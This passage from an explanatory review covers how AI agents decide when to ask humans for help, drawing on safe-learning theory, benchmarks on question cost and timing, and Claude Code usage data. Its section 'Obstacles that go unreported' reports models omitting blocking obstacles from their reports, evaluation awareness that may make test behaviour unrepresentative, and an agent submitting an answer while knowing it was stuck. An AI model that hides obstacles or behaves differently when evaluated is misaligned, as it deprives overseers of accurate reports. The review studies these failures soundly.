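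The later paper's main result is that the agent's regret in reward is also at most about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Average regret and the share of steps with a request therefore both tend to zero, even though the agent can't undo its mistakes. The proof separates the reward the agent loses by reaching worse states than the mentor from what it loses by acting worse in the states it reaches. In the Heaven or Hell problem, nearly all the regret comes from being in the wrong state. Because the agent never sees the risks, its safety bound holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. The proof applies the bound to definitions based on the probabilities of reaching particular states, and this shows that the agent is rarely in a worse state than the mentor. The agent loses at most about T times the added risk in reward by being in worse states.

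The table shows the share of steps on which the algorithm asks for help at random, using the paper's settings. The total share is higher because the algorithm also asks in unfamiliar states.

| Dimensions (n) | Share in 1,000 steps | Share in 1 million steps | Steps needed for a 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 3% | 100 million |
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 1 trillion |
| 5 | 56% | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 73% | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

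A robot with a camera would usually need far more than ten dimensions. The guarantee would still hold, but the robot would ask for help on most steps throughout any realistic working life.

### Two other ways of deferring

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies an agent with a finite list of hypotheses about its environment and its mentor. The mentor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and it has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent periodically picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best plan for it. It takes an action only if the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent has not ruled out. Otherwise, it lets the mentor decide.

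Kosoy's agent can outperform its mentor because it learns which of the safe actions is best. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent does nearly as well as the mentor. If Kosoy's agent looks ahead about H steps, its average regret shrinks roughly as H^(−1/4), while the number of handovers grows roughly as H^(1/4). At H = 10,000, these rates alone would give an average regret of 0.1 and 10 handovers. But the regret bound also includes a factor that exceeds 1,000 when there are 100 hypotheses, so the bound is not useful until H is enormous. Kosoy's result also requires a finite number of states.

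The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) ranks possible models of the world by probability and keeps the most likely ones until they cover a set share β of its belief, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across these models. To decide whether to defer, it samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor's expected reward in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if that estimate is zero.

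Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring tends to zero and that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor would from the situation the agent has reached. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause any event in a very broad class. For any such event, the agent's hypotheses include a world exactly like the real one except that all reward stops once the event occurs. No observation can rule out this hypothesis until the event happens, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing it.

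If the agent initially gives this imagined world probability w, its chance of ever being the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/w. For w = 0.0001, keeping that chance below 1% requires β to be above 0.999999. The designer doesn't need to define or foresee the disaster, but the agent will also avoid harmless novelties. Cohen and Hutter describe the agent as an ideal that is too demanding to compute except with very simple sets of world models, and they give no bound on how long it takes to match the mentor.

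### Fallible mentors, misleading distances and short runs

The results of Plaut and colleagues still hold if the mentor is fallible, but they guarantee less. If a mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, a catastrophe will occur in 63% of runs of 10,000 steps, and the agent may do about as badly. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. They add that their bounds still limit how quickly the agent becomes unsafe.

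The algorithm also assumes that the mentor always gives the same answer in the same state, which a tired operator may not do. Kosoy's guarantee is more sensitive to dangerous advice, because her agent treats an action as safe once it is confident that the mentor might take it.

A poor measure of similarity can undermine the guarantee without warning. If two states look close but need different actions, the agent may act without asking, and the limit on the harm from each mistake no longer applies. Treating similar states as different only causes unnecessary requests. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* discusses spots on X-rays. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres probably carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a measure based only on size would mislead the agent.

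According to the paper, the agent doesn't need to know L or build a full description of its situation; it only needs to measure the distance to the nearest relevant state. But the paper acknowledges that this amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. The algorithm runs without an estimate of L, but a designer needs one to turn the bound into a probability of catastrophe. KnowNo's conformal guarantee avoids this difficulty, but it requires calibration tasks from the same source as the robot's later tasks.

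For short runs, the paper suggests giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so that it doesn't have to learn everything through requests. How much this would help hasn't yet been proved. The paper also says the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because constructing its list of candidate policies takes too much computation.

A mentor may also be unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the request for help with the option of doing nothing, which always earns 0. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent acts only if the situation is close enough to familiar ones and its experience there doesn't already show that acting is harmful. Its average regret tends to zero when situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

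But the agent learns nothing when it does nothing. Liaw and Plaut prove that if every situation is far from familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret tends to zero, because the agent can't safely find out whether acting would be worthwhile. Their approach also requires that stopping is always safe, which may be true of a robot arm in a factory but not of a car in fast traffic.

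## What happens when a learned asking policy is deployed?

An asking policy learns with a particular penalty for asking, a particular helper and a particular set of tasks, and any of these can change once people start to use the agent. Researchers tested the Spot robot and the PPP agent with real people, but each test covered only one kind of work. Most other evidence comes from general-purpose language models that can call a tool to question a simulated user. The researchers in these studies did not train the models to ask, although the models' developers may have. The studies therefore show how conditions of use change the value of a question, but provide less evidence about how well a policy trained under one set of conditions works under another.

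### When the user is busier

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed one or two pieces of information from the descriptions of long tasks, such as the location of a file or the threshold for a "top" customer. A language model played the user and answered only questions about the missing pieces. In one experiment, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of this user. In one, the user was a supervisor sitting with the agent, waiting to answer, and the agent was told not to guess. In another, the user was a colleague who was doing other work but was available. In a third, the user was a very busy executive, and the agent was told to interrupt only if carrying on would lead to a factual failure.

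The agent made 300 attempts with each description at tasks that required choosing and using software tools. Without help, it met 39.3% of the tasks' checkpoints on average. The table shows the gain from help, and the last column divides that gain by the average number of questions per attempt.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain (percentage points) | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
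| Supervisor, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 | 29 |
| Colleague, available | 241 | 23.8 | 30 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 | 38 |
| Executive, very busy | 124 | 16.7 | 40 |

The agent asked the executive 53% fewer questions than the supervisor and lost 35% of the gain, so it mostly dropped the less useful questions. But some of the questions it dropped were valuable. It asked the executive 62 fewer questions than when it had no description of the user, and gained 6.6 points less, or 32 points per missing question. It asked the supervisor 80 more questions than when it had no description, and these added only about 9 points each.

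The burden of asking for help changed only in the agent's instructions. The simulated executive replied as readily as the simulated supervisor, but a real executive might reply an hour later or not at all.

Instructions are also an unreliable way to make agents ask less. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users. Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the burden on users by only 16%. A hard limit on the number of questions reduced it much more.

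Zhang and colleagues measure this burden as an attention cost of 1 to 3 units per question:

cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10).

Here r is how easy the question is to read and answer, from 0 to 20, and v is how worthwhile it is to ask, from 0 to 10. Another language model gives both scores without seeing the reply. A question gets a high v only if the answer is necessary, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or look it up. A clear question (r = 16) about something the agent could have looked up (v = 2) gets a penalty of 1 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 2 units. An equally clear question about an unstated preference (v = 9) gets a penalty of 1.3 units.

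To check the measure, two professional annotators compared pairs of conversations that had the same number of questions. Leaving out ties, they judged the conversation that the measure rated higher to be more tiring 75% of the time. The value score alone agreed with them 73.6% of the time, nearly as often as the full measure, while the number of words in the questions did little better than chance. The annotators were reading simulated conversations, though, and a customer who has to answer the questions may feel differently.

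The table shows how limits affected the eight models. With no limit, their average reward was 49.4 out of 100.

| Questions allowed | Fall in attention cost | Reward lost (points) | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 94% | 80% |

The last two columns differ because the models would have earned about 35 points without asking anything. A limit of one question keeps 86% of the reward but loses half of the gain from asking.

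After the first three questions, asking more earned about 1.8 points of reward per unit of the user's attention. A limit of three questions is therefore better only for users who would give up more than that much reward to save a unit of attention.

The best limit on questions also depends on the model. On telecom support, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. If each unit of cost is worth three points, the three most efficient models do best with two or three questions, and the other five do best with one. A deployer who upgrades the model may need to raise the limit.

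An agent under a limit can still choose its questions poorly. Zhang and colleagues had the models review each proposed question against a record of everything the user had said. Under the same limits, this reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13% with little loss of reward. The review removed 20% of the questions with the lowest value scores and 5% of those with the highest. Without the record, it removed good and bad questions alike.

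### When the answer arrives late

An agent that works for an hour before asking a question may learn that it has been building the wrong thing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly answers lose their value. They used 84 of Pu and colleagues' incomplete tasks and disabled the agents' tool for asking questions. At a chosen point, a simulated user sent the missing information, whether or not the agent had noticed it was missing. This separates the value of an answer from the agent's ability to ask for it.

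The researchers first measured how many actions an agent needed when it had all the information. They then sent the message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number. They expected the value of an answer to fall as the agent committed itself:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)),

where C(t) is the share of actions up to time t that depended on the missing information. If 60% of them did, at most 40% of the value remains. A missing goal affects nearly every action, so its value should fall quickly. A missing input, such as the name of a dataset, affects only the steps that use it.

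The table gives the percentage of cases in which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. A case is one task given to one model, and a constraint is a rule or threshold that the result must satisfy.

| Missing information | Known from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Tool use: input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
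| Code repair: goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Code repair: input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Code repair: constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it after 70% of the work was done did not help. The steepest drop, from 78% to 50%, was a difference of five cases out of 18.

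In code repair, by contrast, an agent that learned the goal after 70% of the work still succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 46% if it never learned it. One possible reason is that a programmer can rewrite a patch and so undo early work. Another is that some of these tasks needed only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment. In a third set of tasks, simulated office work, timing made little difference, partly because agents rarely succeeded even with complete instructions.

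Gulati and colleagues found that even the latest answers about goals, inputs and constraints helped considerably in code repair. This contradicts their conclusion that any kind of answer is worse than none if it arrives after the midpoint. The clearest harm came from supplying the input 90% of the way through the tool-use tasks, where the difference was about two cases out of 28.

The results suggest that the kind of information an agent lacks should affect when it asks. An agent that searches for a while before asking, as in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, should probably ask sooner when it is unsure what it is supposed to produce than when it can't find a file, and sooner still when it can't undo its work.

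Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask, in 300 sessions of office work with a simulated user. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, halfway through on average, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers think these questions came too late to help when the goal is missing. That may be right for the tool-use tasks, but in office work the timing of an answer about the goal had made no reliable difference.

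### When the answer pays off in a later task

A personal assistant may serve the same user for months. Suppose the user dislikes crowded events but has never said so. The assistant doesn't need to know this to book a quiet dinner, but it will need to know it if a festival invitation arrives while the user is offline.

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Now, Use Later*, built a benchmark around such cases, with 20 simulated users who had 284 hidden preferences in total. An agent first worked through an average of about 28 everyday tasks with each user and could ask about anything. It then faced new tasks, one for each hidden preference, and could no longer ask. The researchers chose preferences that an agent would normally act against if it didn't know them.

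The eight models tested passed 15.0% to 23.7% of the later tasks. When they were given the relevant preference, they passed 82.5% to 96.7%. The models could therefore act on a preference but seldom found it out themselves. Telling them in general terms that lasting preferences might be worth asking about closed at most 15.5% of the gap.

Making the agents ask more didn't help much either. When the instructions called for one such question in every early task, seven of the eight models complied, but only 6% to 10% of their questions matched a hidden preference. GPT-5.4's score rose from 15.0% to 24.9%, or about 1.4 more correct decisions per user for about 28 questions. Few people would answer that many questions for so small a gain, though a real preference may matter many times and the benchmark uses each one only once. The benchmark also counts a sensible question as a miss if it concerns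 a preference that isn't on its list.

The training methods described earlier are unlikely to help here, because their rewards end with the current task. A question that helps only in later tasks brings a penalty now and no benefit, so an agent trained this way should learn not to ask it. To encourage such questions, a designer would have to extend the return over many tasks with the same user and give the simulated user preferences that persist between them.

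### When the tasks and the users change

The same model can ask for help much more often in some kinds of work than in others. In Pu and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked the simulated user a question in 73% of attempts at tool-use tasks and 79% of attempts at office tasks, but only 11% of attempts at code repair. Its success rate on code repair was 79% whether or not it could ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts at the same repairs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask. Sonnet therefore probably missed some useful questions in code repair.

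Even on similar tasks, the same model can ask for help at very different rates. Gulati and colleagues took their office tasks from Pu and colleagues' collection, yet all three models asked much less often in the later study. The rate fell from 79% to 23% for Sonnet, from 87% to 52% for GPT-5.2 and from 32% to zero for Gemini 3 Flash. The two studies used different selections of tasks, which may explain part of the difference, and the way each team set up the agents may explain the rest. A published asking rate is therefore a poor predictor of how often a model will ask in another company's product. These models are about a year old, and newer ones score much higher on HiL-Bench.

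Users differ in how much information they volunteer. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, limited to one question, with simulated customers who revealed details only when asked. Reviewing questions against the record raised the reward by 11.7 points with these customers, but lowered it by 2.5 points with simulated customers who followed the benchmarks' original instructions. Nobody knows which kind is closer to real customers, so an asking policy tuned on either could be wrong for the people who eventually use it.

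### What happens with Claude Code

The largest dataset on real users comes from Anthropic's study of Claude Code, which covers late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. In the study, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and the difference grew as tasks became more complex.

New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. The more experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

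Interruptions can reveal questions that the agent should have asked. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). If that share also holds for experienced users, they interrupt for this reason in about 3% of turns. Some of these interruptions fixed plain mistakes that no question would have prevented, so 3% is closer to an upper limit on the missed questions that users noticed, and they would not have noticed every wrong guess. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, which is weak evidence about its asking policy.

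Most of the simulated users in training could only reply to questions. A real user who is watching can also correct an agent that fails to ask, so failing to ask does less harm than it did in training. It does more harm when the user has started a long task and left the room. The same policy may therefore ask too much when the user is watching and too little when the user is away, and the agent may have no direct way to tell which is the case.

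Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Better questions and better programming may both have contributed, and the study doesn't separate their effects. It also doesn't compare sessions in which Claude Code could ask questions with similar sessions in which it couldn't, so it shows how often the agent asks but not how much the answers help.

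### Obstacles that go unreported

An agent that can't open a file can ask for it, work around the problem and report doing so, or work around it without saying so. The last option is the most troublesome for a deployer because neither the request log nor the final report shows that anything was missing.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests, both new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The tests concern what the models reported about their work, so they don't show whether the models also asked for help less often. On most other alignment tests, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra.

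Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that similar scores are reassuring, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness. If this awareness makes a model report obstacles more faithfully, the model could omit them more often in ordinary use than in tests.

HiL-Bench found a similar failure when Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. In both cases, the agent had the information that should have led it to ask for help or give a warning, so a better estimate of its own uncertainty would not have solved the problem.

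### What a deployer should measure

The basic way to measure the value of asking is to compare success with and without help on the same tasks. Total success can be misleading, since Zhang and colleagues' models earned most of their reward without asking anything. A deployer can make the comparison by turning off the ability to ask in a random sample of low-risk tasks. This has to be repeated for each kind of work, because an agent that gains a lot from asking in one kind may gain nothing in another.

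Evaluations should report the distribution of requests per task as well as the average. Without a limit, Zhang and colleagues' models asked an average of 2.84 questions per session, yet a limit of three still reduced attention cost by 36%. A few sessions with many questions probably accounted for much of that cost, which can't be seen from the average alone.

A deployer needs both precision and recall, as in HiL-Bench, to judge how useful the requests are. Precision is easier to measure because every question is in the log. But in the shopping tasks, even agents with no limit uncovered only 31% of the requirements that simulated customers held back, and a reviewer who read only the questions would have missed this. Interruptions, later corrections and checks of finished work for unreported obstacles can help find the missing questions. The deployer should also check whether the agent followed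 the answers, since ARIA's agent often ignored the advice it requested.

Gain per question can be a misleading summary because it favours agents that rarely ask. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question of the five models that Pu and colleagues tested. But it asked in only 18% of attempts, and help raised its success rate by 4.8 points, a smaller gain than three of the other four models had.

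Calculating the results with several different penalties for asking a question is more informative. In Pu and colleagues' experiment with different users, the penalty can be set in points of progress on the task. If each question carries a penalty of less than about 9 points, the supervisor instructions give the best result after subtracting the penalty. Between 9 and 32 points, saying nothing about the user works best, and between 32 and 40, the executive instructions do. Above 40 points, the agent shouldn't ask at all. A deployer who doesn't know exactly how much users mind being interrupted may still know which of these ranges they fall into.
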